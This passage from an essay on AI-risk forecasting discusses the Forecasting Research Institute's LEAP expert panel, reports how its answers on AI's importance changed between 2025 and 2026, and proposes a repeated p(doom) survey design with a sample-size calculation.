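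The most popular questions on these sites are also poor substitutes for questions drawn from interviews. McCaslin and colleagues found that about a third of the sites' longer-term AI questions concerned society, politics or the economy, compared with about a quarter of the questions from their interviews. Questions about harm done by AI made up 7% of the sites' questions and 20% of the interview questions. Someone who follows the sites will see many forecasts about what governments might do, but few about the events that forecasters say would change their p(doom) most.

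### A survey that could settle the question

LEAP already has most of what such a survey would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year programme that began in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that returning to a consistent panel lets researchers follow each person's forecasts over time, which may help them tell real changes of mind from noise.

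In the summer of 2025, the panel's participants estimated how AI would compare with earlier technologies by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The panel asked again in April and May 2026, the first time it had repeated a question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

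That question was about AI's importance, not its danger, and nine months passed between the two answers. But the same method would work for p(doom). The catastrophe forecasts of May and June 2026 could serve as a baseline if the institute asks the same people the same question again, with the same scenarios and threshold.

Panel size matters because individual answers vary so much. Suppose two answers from the same worried person typically differ by about ten percentage points by chance. With 264 such people, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an average change of about 1.7 points. With eleven people, the change would have to be more than 8 points for them to have the same chance. The concerned experts' average in spring 2023 fell by only 4.6 points.

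Because all participants live through the same events, researchers would need to repeat the survey around several scheduled political events, and in ordinary weeks for comparison, even if they recruited more people. They could randomly assign half the panel to answer just before each event and the other half just after, so that people would not simply repeat a figure they remembered giving a few days earlier.

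Each participant should give an overall p(doom), the chance of an adequate government response, and the risk with and without that response. Researchers could then separate political from technical revisions. If participants also said beforehand how they would react to each outcome, researchers could check whether they followed their plans or were swayed by the mood at the time.

Participants in the 2023 project have already recorded what they would think if particular policies and technical results came about by 2030, and researchers could go back to them as the outcomes become known. The November 2028 presidential election would be the best test of how forecasts respond to a sudden change in American policy, but LEAP's three years will be over by then unless the institute extends it.
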